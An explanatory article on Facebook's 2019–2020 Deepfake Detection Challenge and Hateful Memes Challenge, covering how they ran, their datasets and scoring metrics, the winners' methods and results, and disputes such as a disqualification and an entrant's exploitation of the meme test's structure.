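# Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge and Hateful Memes Challenge

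## What were the Deepfake Detection Challenge and the Hateful Memes Challenge?

The Deepfake Detection Challenge and the Hateful Memes Challenge were public machine-learning competitions that Facebook, now Meta, ran between September 2019 and December 2020. Each invited outsiders to write software that recognises one kind of harmful post. In the first, the software had to estimate how likely a short video clip was to be a deepfake, which here meant a video in which a neural network (a program that learns from examples) has replaced one person's face with another's. In the second, it had to estimate how likely a meme, here a picture with text on it, was to be hate speech. The best deepfake detector judged about 65% of the clips in the final test correctly, according to Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). The best meme classifier scored 0.845 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing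 and 1 is perfect, according to Facebook's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020).

### How the competitions ran

Facebook (2019) announced the deepfake contest on 5 September 2019. Its partners were Microsoft, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit that brings together technology companies, media organisations and civil-society groups) and academics from six universities: Cornell Tech, MIT, Oxford, UC Berkeley, the University of Maryland at College Park and the University at Albany–SUNY. Facebook (2019) reported that advisers from two more, the Technical University of Munich and the University of Naples Federico II, joined in October, but the company's later timeline lists all eight universities at the launch.

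Facebook set aside more than $10 million for the dataset, research grants and prizes. The prizes came to $1 million, half of it for the winner. Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, offered up to $1 million in computing credits over two years. Any entrant could request at least $1,000 in credits, and up to $10,000 once their entry showed promise. AWS also planned to host the data and lent machine-learning engineers.

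In October 2019 Facebook gave researchers a first batch of about 5,000 clips and asked for comments. On 11 December it released the full training set of about 115,000 clips at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and opened the contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. The 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models when the contest closed on 31 March 2020. Facebook ran the final test in April and May and announced the winners on 12 June. Its own researchers also entered, though they were not eligible for a prize. Their last submission had run-time problems in the final test and did not appear on the leaderboard.

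The smaller meme contest opened on 12 May 2020 on DrivenData, another competition site, with $100,000 in prizes (Facebook, *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content*, 2020). Trained annotators rebuilt memes from social media with stock photographs that Facebook had licensed from Getty Images, so that researchers could legally share the pictures. Because the collection contains real hate speech, only researchers who accepted strict terms could see it.

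Memes made an interesting test because neither the text nor the image has to be offensive alone. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give the mild example of the sentence "love the way you smell today" on a picture of a skunk. Each is harmless alone, but together they make an insult. Software that detects it has to be multimodal, meaning that it uses image and text together. A unimodal program, which uses only one of them, has no evidence of the insult.

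DrivenData's *Hateful Memes* page lists 3,930 people in the first phase, which was for development, and 3,166 in the second, which was for prizes and ended in October 2020. Facebook named the winners on 11 December, and the top five teams presented their work in the NeurIPS competition track. Prize-winners in both contests had to publish their code.

### Why Facebook ran them

The first reason was volume. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) notes that a forensic expert can examine one important video, but not each of the hundreds of thousands that people upload every day. Kiela and colleagues made the same case for memes. This is a good argument for some kind of automation, but it does not settle how accurate the software has to be. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, set a fairly low standard. He told Kahn (2020), in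 *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, that an imperfect detector could still deter less skilled forgers and reduce the workload of human reviewers.

The company also believed that shared data speeds up research. In its announcement, it cited ImageNet, a benchmark that helped fuel the boom in neural networks, and GLUE, a set of tests that did something similar for language software. Deepfake research had no equivalent. Few laboratories could afford to build one, because a detector may need hundreds of thousands of fakes to learn from, and the most common face-swapping method took about a day of computing for each pair of faces.

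Schroepfer's account, in a post for Facebook, begins with a spring 2019 meeting with the company's AI Red Team, whose job is to think like an attacker. Researchers kept publishing better ways to make fakes, forgers were using that work, and hardly anyone was building detectors. Schroepfer found this imbalance frustrating and wanted to use prize money to correct it. As late as June 2020, Schroepfer said of deepfakes on Facebook's platforms, "It is not currently a big issue", and explained that the company wanted to prepare in advance.

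### The steering committee and its report

A new Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity at the Partnership on AI was responsible for overseeing the deepfake contest. Its first members included the BBC, the New York Times, CBC/Radio-Canada, XPRIZE, the anti-misinformation group First Draft, and WITNESS, which works on video and human rights. Facebook and Microsoft also had seats, and Amazon joined later. The Partnership promised that the committee would independently oversee the contest, including its scoring.

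The word "independently" seems generous, because three of the companies behind the contest sat on the committee that supervised it. More importantly, WITNESS (2020) notes that the committee formed too late to have any say in how Facebook built the dataset. It could shape the scoring rules, the use of the challenge fund and the terms for sharing entries. But a detector learns from its examples, so the decisions about the dataset mattered most for what the entries could recognise.

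The Partnership published its lessons on 12 March 2020, before entries had closed and three months before anyone knew the results. The lessons are therefore based on its experience of governing the contest, not on the outcome. *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Leibowicz, 2020) presents them as six insights with recommendations.

Much of the argument is about the limits of detection. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) recounts the report's example of a 2019 video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, which someone had slowed down so that she seemed drunk. The edit involved no neural network, so a deepfake detector would have no basis for flagging it. A false caption on a genuine video misleads people just as well, and plenty of AI-generated video is harmless. The report therefore recommends using detectors to sort posts for human review. WITNESS cites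 supporting evidence from a survey of fact-checks about the coronavirus, in which 59% of the videos were existing footage that someone had reworked or put in a false context.

The report recommends that contests use data resembling what really circulates and scoring rules that discourage overfitting, which means learning the quirks of particular examples instead of the general pattern. The rules should also account for how vastly genuine videos outnumber fakes, though half the clips in Facebook's final test were fake. Organisers should consult outsiders before designing the dataset, repeat contests often because techniques change within months, and have friendly attackers probe the results. Part of the prize money should go to usable interfaces and to explanations, such as a box drawn around the altered part of a face. The report also advises organisers to agree on goals early and give participants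 time to build trust; the committee had arrived after work on the dataset had begun.

The hardest problem in the report is deciding who should get the detectors. Journalists and fact-checkers outside the big companies need them. At workshops that WITNESS held in Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, participants asked for cheap tools that show how they reached a result, since reporters have to justify their findings to a sceptical audience. But people who make fakes can use the same tools to improve their fakes.

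Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, describe how a forger can use access to a detector to defeat it. Someone with a copy of the trained detector can train a new generator against it until the fakes pass. Someone who can only submit videos and see the results can keep making small changes to a video until one version passes. They calculate that a detector that is 99.9% accurate would be fooled after about 1,000 tries on average. This assumes that each altered copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, which may not be true of near-identical copies of one video, but unlimited attempts still clearly favour the forger.

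As a compromise, the March report proposed giving trusted parties the code at once, publishing the research, and releasing the code to everyone six to twelve months later. Leibowicz and colleagues later proposed tiers of access, in which a few parties would get the strongest detectors and vetted users would get weaker, rate-limited versions. But if access is restricted, newsrooms in poorer countries may never get it, so Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021) treat fair access as a separate goal in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*.

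Facebook's contest, by contrast, required winners to make their code public. But Schroepfer told Kahn that Facebook would borrow ideas from the winning detector and not run the same software, partly so that nobody could learn to trick its system by studying the public code.

### Hidden tests

Both contests used a hidden test set, which is a set of labelled examples that the organisers keep to themselves. Without one, a high score may only mean that a model has memorised its training material. Keeping the test set secret also addresses a bias that Dolhansky and colleagues describe. Researchers who build a dataset know how they made the fakes, so their own detector would have an unfair advantage on it.

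Deepfake entrants submitted their code, and Kaggle ran it on a public test set of 4,000 clips hidden from them, then posted the score on a leaderboard. But an entrant who submits fifty versions and keeps the best has partly tuned the model to those clips, and some of the gain is luck. Facebook therefore decided the prizes after submissions had closed, using a private test set of 10,000 other clips, which it also called the "black box" set. The meme contest likewise had a "seen" test set, in use from May 2020, and a new "unseen" one for the prize phase, with a limit on the number of submissions.

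### How the scores work

Suppose a detector rates six clips, three fake and three real. The last column anticipates log loss, the score that decided the deepfake prizes.

| Clip | Truth | Estimated probability of "fake" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fake | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | fake | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| C | real | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| D | fake | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| E | real | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| F | real | 0.05 | 0.05 |

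If the detector flags everything above 0.5, it flags A and B and misses D. *Accuracy*, the share of all clips it judges correctly, is five out of six, or 83%. *Precision*, the share of flagged clips that are fake, is 100%. *Recall*, the share of fakes that it flags, is two out of three, or 67%. With a cut-off of 0.25, the detector flags A, B, C and D. Recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 75%, but accuracy stays at 83%, so it doesn't reflect the change in the detector's behaviour.

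*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a random fake gets a higher rating than a random real clip. Three fakes and three real clips make nine pairs, and the detector orders all of them correctly except one, in which D, a fake, ranks below C, a real clip. AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. *Average precision* also uses the ranking. It is the mean of the precision measured at each fake going down the list. Precision is 1 at the first fake, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so the average is 0.92.

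*Log loss* judges the probabilities themselves:

log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Here n is the number of clips, p is the estimated probability that a clip is fake, and y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real clip. For each clip, one of the two terms is zero, so the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector gave the correct label. The six penalties average 0.39, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% gets a penalty of −ln 0.5 = ln 2 = 0.693 on every clip, so any score above 0.693 is worse than answering 50% every time. Confident mistakes can push a score above that level. If the detector in this example had rated clip D at 0.01 instead of 0.30, its accuracy at the 0.5 cut-off would still be 83%, but its log loss would rise to 0.96.

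The meme contest used AUROC as its main score. It also used accuracy, because half the test memes were hateful and accuracy is easier to interpret. The choice of score affects which models do well. Halving every probability in the table doesn't change the order of the clips, so AUROC stays at 0.89, but log loss rises to 0.66 and a 0.5 cut-off no longer flags any clips.

These scores come from a test that is half fake, so they don't show how a detector would perform on a platform where fakes are rare. That depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos, about 99% of its flags are right when half of all videos are fake. Leibowicz and colleagues put the real ratio at millions of genuine videos for every synthetic one. With one fake among a million uploads, the same detector would wrongly flag about 10,000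 real videos and correctly flag at most one fake.

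## Why did the best deepfake detectors do so much worse on videos from the internet?

The detectors probably did worse because they had learned to recognise Facebook's fakes better than fakes in general. Facebook made every training clip itself, using paid actors and a few face-swapping methods. It made half of the final test in the same way, and the best entries did well on that half. On the other half, which Facebook had collected from the internet, they scored little better than a program that answers 50% every time.

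### How Facebook made the clips

Facebook paid 3,426 actors to talk on camera in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings, without professional lighting or makeup. All of them agreed to let software alter their faces, unlike the people in most earlier datasets, whose footage often came from YouTube. The shoot produced 48,190 videos, or about 38 days of footage, but Dolhansky and colleagues had the time and computing power to use only 960 of the actors, with 486 in the training set, 214 in the public test set and 260 in the private one. Nobody appeared in more than one set, so a detector could not succeed by memorizing faces from the training set.

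Most of the fakes came from an autoencoder, a neural network with two parts. The encoder compresses a picture into a short numerical description, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that description. To swap Anna's face for Ben's, the software trains one encoder on both people and a separate decoder for each. The shared encoder learns what the two have in common, such as pose and lighting, and each decoder learns to draw one person. The software then encodes a frame of Anna and passes the result to Ben's decoder, which draws Ben's face in Anna's pose.

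Each pair of people needs its own model. An initial group of 857 actors gave more than 360,000 possible pairs, and training a model for each would have taken a single graphics processor almost 1,000 years. Facebook therefore matched people who looked alike, which also tended to give better fakes, and trained models for 6,683 pairs.

The other methods made up a minority of the fakes. One warped the pixels of one face to fit another, frame by frame, and the result could look convincing in a still but was obviously fake in motion. Three used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. These worked badly in poor light, and the one based on a system called StyleGAN often left the eyes looking in different directions. Facebook included some poor fakes on purpose, since careless forgers make them too. It used the same blending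 procedure for every method to paste the new face back into the original frame.

The finished training set had 119,154 ten-second clips, of which 100,000 were fake.

### What the two tests contained

All 4,000 clips in the public test set showed actors who were not in the training set. Half of the clips were fake, and some of the fakes were made with StyleGAN, which Facebook had not used for the training set. Facebook also distorted about 79% of the clips. It blurred or rotated them, added noise, lowered the resolution, changed the frame rate, or moved text, shapes and other people's faces across the picture. The training clips had no such distortions, so entrants had to add their own.

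The private test set had 10,000 clips, again half of them fake. Facebook made 5,000 of these from its own footage, with new actors but without StyleGAN. The other 5,000 were genuine videos and deepfakes from the internet. Facebook added makeup tutorials and paintings, which might confuse a detector, and new distortions such as a dog mask and a flower crown like those in social media apps. The crown was the hardest overlay for the detectors, although it covers only part of the forehead. Facebook also put the logos of deepfake YouTube channels on genuine videos to catch any model that had learned to treat a logo as a sign of a fake.

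### How the winners scored

Selim Seferbekov, a machine-learning engineer at the mapping company Mapbox, won first prize. The table shows the five winners' ranks on the public test and their log loss on the private test. Lower log loss is better, and answering 50% for every video gives 0.693.

| Team | Public rank | All private clips | Challenge-made clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
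| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 37 | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NtechLab | 6 | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

Seferbekov ranked fourth of the five on challenge-made clips but won because he had the best score of the five on the internet clips. NtechLab ranked first on challenge-made clips, but on the internet clips it did worse than it would have by answering 50% every time. Seferbekov's log loss of 0.198 on challenge-made clips means that his model typically gave the correct label a probability of about 0.82 (the geometric mean). On the internet clips, that probability fell to 0.52.

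The split also shows that new faces and new distortions alone don't explain the drop, since the challenge-made half had both and the detectors coped with them. But that half had no new face-swapping methods, whereas the internet clips came from unknown software, cameras and editing. Kahn suggests that the cause was probably subtle differences between Facebook's fakes and those in circulation. One possible difference is the blending procedure, since a detector could learn the traces it leaves and miss fakes blended another way. Outsiders can't check this on the original test because Facebook never released the internet clips.

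On the internet clips, the best models still reached an average precision of 0.753 and an AUROC of 0.734, which Dolhansky and colleagues saw as evidence that training on their dataset carries over to real deepfakes. These scores are compatible with the poor log loss because they depend only on how a model ranks the clips, and the ranking can be useful even when the probabilities are too confident.

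They also found that models that scored well on challenge-made clips tended to score well on internet clips. I would give this less weight, because many entries were no better than guessing, and such models do badly on both kinds of clip, which alone produces some correlation. Among the strongest entries, the order changed a great deal. WM, for example, rose from 37th to second.

Even so, the researchers' paper and Facebook's results post, which four of them helped to write, both call deepfake detection "an unsolved problem".

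Other strong entries also did worse on the private test. *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*, by Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, describes their IQT Labs group's entry, which analysed sound as well as pictures. The entry's log loss worsened from 0.44 on the public test to 0.56 on the private one, but it fell only one place in the ranking.

### What does 65.18% measure?

The contest's two best-known scores come from different models. The top model on the public test scored 82.56%, and Seferbekov's model scored 65.18% on the private test. The 17-point gap therefore doesn't show how far any single detector's score fell, although Neowin's *Facebook announces the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge* credited both scores to Seferbekov.

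It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Facebook's results post describes both as accuracy, but Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) and Facebook's website for the challenge describe both as average precision. Neowin's report on the results also used "average precision", so Facebook may have reworded its post later. But according to VentureBeat, Schroepfer told reporters at the time that the winning models had 82% accuracy.

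A later experiment makes the first reading doubtful. Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay ran the winning programs on the 5,000 challenge-made clips that Facebook had released from the private test (*Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*). Seferbekov's model judged 92.68% of them correctly. If its accuracy on all 10,000 clips was 65.18%, its accuracy on the internet half must have been 2 × 65.18 − 92.68, or about 38%. That is much worse than tossing a coin, and hard to reconcile with a log loss slightly better than guessing.

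The 65% figure is also hard to read as average precision over the whole test. The best models reached an average precision of 0.753 on the internet clips alone, and adding the easier half should normally raise it. Trabelsi and colleagues take 65% to be the accuracy on internet videos only. That reading fits the other numbers best and would put the model's overall accuracy at about 79%, but Facebook's own pages apply the figure to the whole private test. The log losses are a safer guide because they decided the prizes and their meaning is not disputed.

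### What the winning detectors had in common

All five winners used only the pictures, not the sound. Their programs found and cropped the faces in a video, then passed them to neural networks already trained on other datasets to recognise everyday objects or actions. The winners had trained these networks further to detect deepfakes.

*DeepFake Detection (DFDC) Solution*, which Seferbekov published as selimsef, scored 32 frames from each video separately. It used five copies of the image classifier EfficientNet-B7, each trained from a different random starting point. If enough frames looked clearly fake, the program averaged only those frames' scores. On the public leaderboard, this rule improved a smaller model's log loss from 0.25 to 0.22.

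Several winners also hid parts of the faces during training. A network trained on fakes with flaws around the mouth may learn to rely on that area alone, and then miss a fake with a perfect mouth. Seferbekov's program removed pieces of the face, while WM used a second network to find the most revealing areas and crop or hide them. NtechLab tried another remedy for overfitting, called mixup, which blends a fake frame with its genuine original and trains the network to estimate the proportions.

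Every winner combined several models. Facebook wrote in its post that all of them used EfficientNet, but Howard and Pan, the two doctors behind the Medics' system, explain in their notes, *DFDC*, that they tried it and left it out of their final system. They relied mainly on seven networks that analyse short stretches of video, hoping that unnatural movement would be a more general clue than patterns in single frames. They scored lowest of the five winners on challenge-made clips but second-best on internet clips, which gives this idea some support. Trabelsi and colleagues also found that the Medics' system shared the fewest mistakes with the others.

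None of the top entries used digital forensics methods, such as checking for the faint noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in its pictures. Human experts often rely on such traces. Facebook suggested that either these methods don't help with this task or few entrants knew them well.

### The disqualification of All Faces Are Real

Seferbekov was not first in the preliminary standings. Facebook removed the top two teams from the prize places for training on outside data that it said the rules did not allow. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* describes what happened to the leading team, All Faces Are Real.

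The rules allowed outside data if it was free to all entrants and the team announced it on the contest forum before the deadline. The team All Faces Are Real used a public collection of faces from Flickr and pictures it took from YouTube videos. The videos carried a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone reuse a work, even commercially, if they credit its creator.

Facebook objected that some of the material "clearly appears to infringe third party rights" and asked the team to provide permission from the people shown. The team had no such permission and could not identify the people. It replied that it had followed the rule on outside data, and that Facebook was applying a stricter rule about documenting winning entries, which Kaggle had never explained in this context. Other competitors had also found the rules unclear. Seferbekov's forum question about using YouTube videos went unanswered for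 three months.

Facebook's concern was reasonable. The person who uploads a video can license the footage even if some of the people in it never agreed to help train a face-analysis system, and Facebook had hired actors to avoid this problem. The team's complaint about procedure is also strong, because the team learned of the requirement only after it had apparently won. The final leaderboard lists the team seventh, with a log loss of 0.445.

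The case may also help explain the gap between the two halves of the test. Both teams that led the preliminary standings had trained on outside data, which suggests that more varied faces helped, though their methods may also have differed in other ways.

### Precision when fakes are rare

Even the internet half of the test was kinder than a real platform, where deepfakes are a tiny share of uploads. Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019), in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, proposed a measure called weighted precision to correct for this:

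wP = TP / (TP + αFP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags (true positives), and FP is the number of genuine videos it flags (false positives). The factor α is the number of genuine videos per fake on the platform, divided by the same ratio in the test. It scales the false positives to match the mix of videos on the platform.

In a hypothetical test with 5,000 fakes and 5,000 genuine clips, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine clips has 4,500 true positives and 250 false positives.

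| α | Weighted false alarms | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 94.7% |
| 100 | 25,000 | 15.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000,000 | about 0.002% |

The detector is the same in every row. With a million genuine videos for each fake, only about one flag in 55,600 would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at that ratio, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a million genuine videos.

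A test with only 5,000 genuine clips can't measure such a low false-alarm rate. A single false alarm would cut the detector's weighted precision at α = 1,000,000 from 100% to 0.4%. The 2019 paper estimated a realistic α at about 40 million but used 100 for this reason. The organisers ranked entrants by log loss because weighted precision was too small and too noisy to separate them.

The formula can also be applied to the winner's actual results. At a threshold that caught only the most obvious 10% of the fakes among the internet clips, 98% of the clips that Seferbekov's model flagged were fake. At α = 100, that precision would fall to about 33%. At a threshold that caught 90% of the fakes, precision was 54% in the test and would be about 1.2% at α = 100.

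Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, told Skibba (2020), in *Accuracy Eludes Competitors in Facebook Deepfake Detection Challenge*, "It is the false positives that kill you." How much harm false positives do depends on how the detector is used. An expert who already suspects a video can use the score as one more piece of evidence. A platform that scans every upload has to pay people to catch the false alarms, or it will penalise users who did nothing wrong.

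## What did the Hateful Memes Challenge measure, and how well did the winners do?

The Hateful Memes Challenge tested whether a program could tell a hateful meme from harmless ones that share its picture or its words. The winning entry, by Ron Zhu, reached an AUROC of 0.845 and classified 73.2% of the final test memes correctly. It beat Facebook's own models, but its accuracy was only 10.7 percentage points above the 62.5% that a program would have scored by answering "not hateful" every time.

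Facebook designed the dataset to rule out shortcuts like those the deepfake detectors had probably learned. The design accidentally created another shortcut, which at least one entrant used to score higher than people had on an earlier test.

### What counted as hate speech

Kiela and colleagues define hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people because of characteristics such as race, nationality, immigration status, religion, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or disease. The attack can be violent or dehumanising language, a claim that a group is inferior, or a call to exclude or segregate it. Under this definition, comparing people to animals or objects is dehumanising, and mocking a hate crime is also hate speech.

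The rules make exceptions for memes that insult a famous person for reasons unrelated to a protected characteristic, and for memes that attack a group that spreads hate, such as a terrorist organisation. But a meme that equates such an organisation with an ethnic group is still hateful. Applying these rules often takes knowledge that is in neither the picture nor the text. For example, a program that doesn't recognise a terrorist group's emblem can't tell whether the second exception applies.

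Some earlier datasets had a separate category for posts that are offensive but not hateful. The Hateful Memes researchers left it out because the border between the two is unclear and a third category would make the result harder to act on.

The development set was a small labelled set that entrants used to tune their programs. About 47% of its hateful memes attacked people for their race or ethnicity and 39% for their religion, and a meme could fall into both groups. The most common kinds of attack were comparisons with criminals, negative stereotypes and jokes about hate crimes.

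### Benign confounders

Facebook added benign confounders to force programs to use the picture and the text together. These are harmless memes that differ from a hateful one only in the picture or only in the text. The researchers made one of each kind for their skunk meme, an example that is mean rather than hateful and isn't in the dataset.

| Picture | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | "love the way you smell today" | mean |
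| Roses | "love the way you smell today" | harmless |
| Skunk | "skunks have a very particular smell" | harmless |

A program that reads only the text has to give the first two memes the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. A program that looks only at the picture has the same problem with the first and third. Only a program that uses both can get all three right.

The confounders also make single words less useful as clues. For example, "dishwasher" is common in the hateful memes because some of them use it as an insult for women. But it is also common in harmless memes that pair the same text with a different picture, so a program can't treat the word alone as proof of hate.

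### How Facebook built the dataset

Facebook began with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. After it removed duplicates and images that weren't memes, 162,000 remained. Annotators from an outside company then kept only memes in English and rejected those with nudity, self-harm, calls to violence and similar material. They also rejected memes with slurs, because a program can recognise a slur from the text alone. This left about 46,000 candidates.

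The annotators next rebuilt each meme with a stock photograph that preserved its meaning, and dropped the meme if they could not find a suitable photograph. Three annotators rated each rebuilt meme as hateful, not hateful or unsure. Experts reviewed the memes with serious disagreements, and Facebook discarded any on which the experts also disagreed.

Annotators then tried to make each hateful meme harmless in two ways, by replacing only the picture and by replacing only the text. If no new text worked, the picture was hateful by itself. If no new picture worked, the text was probably hateful by itself, although the annotators may have failed to find a suitable picture. When one part of a meme was hateful by itself, it was nearly always the text.

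The finished dataset had 10,000 memes, with 8,500 for training, 500 in the development set and 1,000 in the seen test set. Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes per finished meme, or about 4,500 hours in total. Because there were so few examples, Facebook expected entrants to adapt models already trained on much larger collections of captioned pictures, rather than train new ones from scratch.

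This process limits what we can conclude from a good score. The test contained English-language memes from American groups and excluded most slurs and extreme material. It also excluded cases on which experts disagreed, which moderators still have to decide.

### How well people and Facebook's models did

The annotators often disagreed about what was hateful. The revised version of the paper gives a Cohen's kappa of 68.4%, slightly higher than the 67.2% in the first version. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

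κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 68.4% means they agree about 84% of the time. The researchers call this level of agreement "moderate".

A different group of annotators labelled the seen test set and matched the official labels 84.7% of the time. Agreement was between 83% and 87% in each of the ten batches, so a few careless raters didn't skew the average. But people also produced the official labels, so 84.7% measures agreement between two groups and isn't a ceiling on accuracy. A program could in principle exceed it by learning the habits of the group that produced the official labels.

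Facebook's own models did much worse. In the revised paper, a language model given only the text classified 62.8% of the seen test memes correctly. The best multimodal model, a version of VisualBERT pretrained on captioned photographs, reached 69.5%.

The text-only score is above 50% partly because of how Facebook composed the test. One tenth of the memes were hateful even without combining text and image, usually because of their text, and another tenth were random harmless memes. A program that got this fifth right and guessed on the rest would score 60%. The confounders therefore seem to have removed most, though perhaps not all, of the advantage a program could get from text alone.

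Many accounts give the best multimodal score as 64.73%, which comes from the first version of the paper, before Facebook corrected labels in the dataset. The old figure still appears in the third-placed team's paper, *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020), and Fitzpatrick's *Meet the winners of the Hateful Memes Challenge* compares the winners with a model "under 65%". Using the old figure makes the winners' progress look almost five percentage points larger than using the revised one.

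### How entrants could find the hateful memes by comparing them

In the skunk example, the mean meme shares its picture with one harmless meme and its text with the other, while the two harmless memes have neither in common. Anyone who finds such a triplet in the test can pick out the hateful meme from this pattern, without understanding any of the three. The confounders work only if a program judges each meme separately.

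Zhong (2020) used this pattern in *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech*. Zhong's program grouped memes that had identical text or nearly identical pictures. In each triplet, it labelled the meme in the middle as hateful and the other two as harmless. These labels were correct for about 98% of the triplet memes in the development set. The program then added the triplets from both test sets to its training data, with the inferred labels.

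Zhong's second rule, for memes that came in pairs, gave the higher-rated meme in each pair a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. For example, ratings of 0.48 and 0.45 would become 1 and 0, turning a tiny and perhaps meaningless difference into certainty.

Zhong reports an accuracy of 86.8% and an AUROC of 0.923 in the second phase, and says the rules improved both by more than 13%. Triplets made up about 40% of the development and test sets. If a program gets 98% of those memes right and 70% of the others, its overall accuracy is about 81%. Zhong acknowledges that the rules may not be practical in the real world, where people don't upload a hateful meme together with two matching harmless ones.

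In *Phase 2 Submissions Cheating?*, a thread on DrivenData's forum, the entrant VictorCallejas noted that some teams had an AUROC of about 0.90 and suspected that they were searching for repeated pictures and text. Several people replied that no rule prohibited this. One compared it to finding any other pattern in data. Another accepted the method but wanted another round in which each prediction had to be independent of the other test memes, as in some speaker-recognition contests.

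That rule would have solved the problem. The organisers had kept only the labels secret, so entrants could study the test memes and submit a file of answers. In the deepfake contest, entrants submitted code and never saw the test clips. The meme contest allowed only three submissions in the final phase, but this limit did little to stop entrants from comparing memes with each other, which required no feedback from the leaderboard.

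The unseen test set had new memes, so entrants could no longer use any labels they had worked out for the seen test. The organisers also added harmless memes that VisualBERT had wrongly classified as hateful. Lippe, Holla and colleagues count 674 of these in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020). But the new test still contained triplets, so it was only a partial remedy.

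DrivenData also warned that it would disqualify anyone it caught cheating. The organisers had banned pseudo-labels, meaning labels that a program assigns to test items and then trains on, and Zhong's treatment of the triplets fits this description. DrivenData reviewed the top entries and updated the leaderboard before the winners presented their work. In the paper, Zhong calls the work "the winning solution", but Zhong isn't among the five winners Facebook announced.

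### The winners' scores

The table gives the official results on the unseen test set. The last column shows how many percentage points each entry gained over answering "not hateful" every time.

| Place | Entrant | AUROC | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ron Zhu | 0.845 | 73.2% | 10.7 |
| 2 | Niklas Muennighoff | 0.831 | 69.5% | 7.0 |
| 3 | HateDetectron | 0.811 | 76.5% | 14.0 |
| 4 | Kingsterdam | 0.805 | 73.9% | 11.4 |
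| 5 | Vlad Sandulescu | 0.794 | 74.3% | 11.8 |

The gains are small because 1,250 of the 2,000 memes were harmless. (Lippe and colleagues, who entered as Kingsterdam, count 1,271.) The third-placed team had the best accuracy and the second-placed team had the worst. This is possible because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off for labelling a meme hateful. Muennighoff's program ranked the memes well, so a different cut-off might have improved its accuracy considerably.

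HateDetectron's score of 76.5% can't be compared directly with the human score of 84.7% because they come from different test sets. The human score comes from the seen set, where half of the memes were hateful and always giving the same answer would score only 50%. HateDetectron's score comes from the unseen set, for which nobody reported a human score, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Kingsterdam tested its final system on both sets, which allows a fairer comparison with Facebook's models. On the seen set, the system had an AUROC of 0.791, against 0.714 for the best model in the first version of Facebook's paper. On the unseen set, it scored slightly higher, at 0.805. The new test was not harder for this system, even though Facebook had filled a third of it with memes that fooled VisualBERT. Kingsterdam used a different model, UNITER, which may have made different mistakes.

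### How the winning programs worked

All five winners combined the predictions of several models. HateDetectron, the team of Velioglu and Rose, trained many versions of VisualBERT and used the majority vote of the best 27. They also added 428 memes to the training set. Of these, 328 came from another public collection, whose labels they considered mostly wrong and corrected by hand.

Kingsterdam found that its models did well when a hateful meme and a harmless one shared a picture but had different text, and struggled when only the pictures differed. This suggests that the models relied mainly on the text. To correct this, the team showed them the same-text examples three times as often during training. It also gave more weight to mistakes on hateful memes, which made up only 36% of the training set. Unlike Zhong's program, Kingsterdam's used the relationship between memes only in training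 and judged each test meme separately.

The improved system still lacked basic knowledge. It missed hateful memes about Muslims and wheelchair users, and didn't recognise Anne Frank or the Ku Klux Klan. If a model detects a girl in a picture but can't identify her as Anne Frank, it will miss a joke about the Holocaust.

Zhu (2020), in *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain*, tried to supply such knowledge from outside. The program removed the text from each picture so that it wouldn't interfere with the image analysis, then sent the picture to Google's web entity detection, which uses similar images online to suggest names for the people, things or events in it. Zhu preferred this to a fixed source such as Wikipedia because new memes appear every few days. The program gave the names to some of its models as extra words, each linked to the relevant part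 of the picture. This helped two of the model types Zhu tried, but had little effect on two others or made them worse.

Zhu notes that correctly naming a person or event solves only part of the problem, because the program also needs information about how that person or event relates to the rest of the meme. Zhu suggested adding a knowledge graph, a database of facts about how things are connected, but did not build one for the contest.

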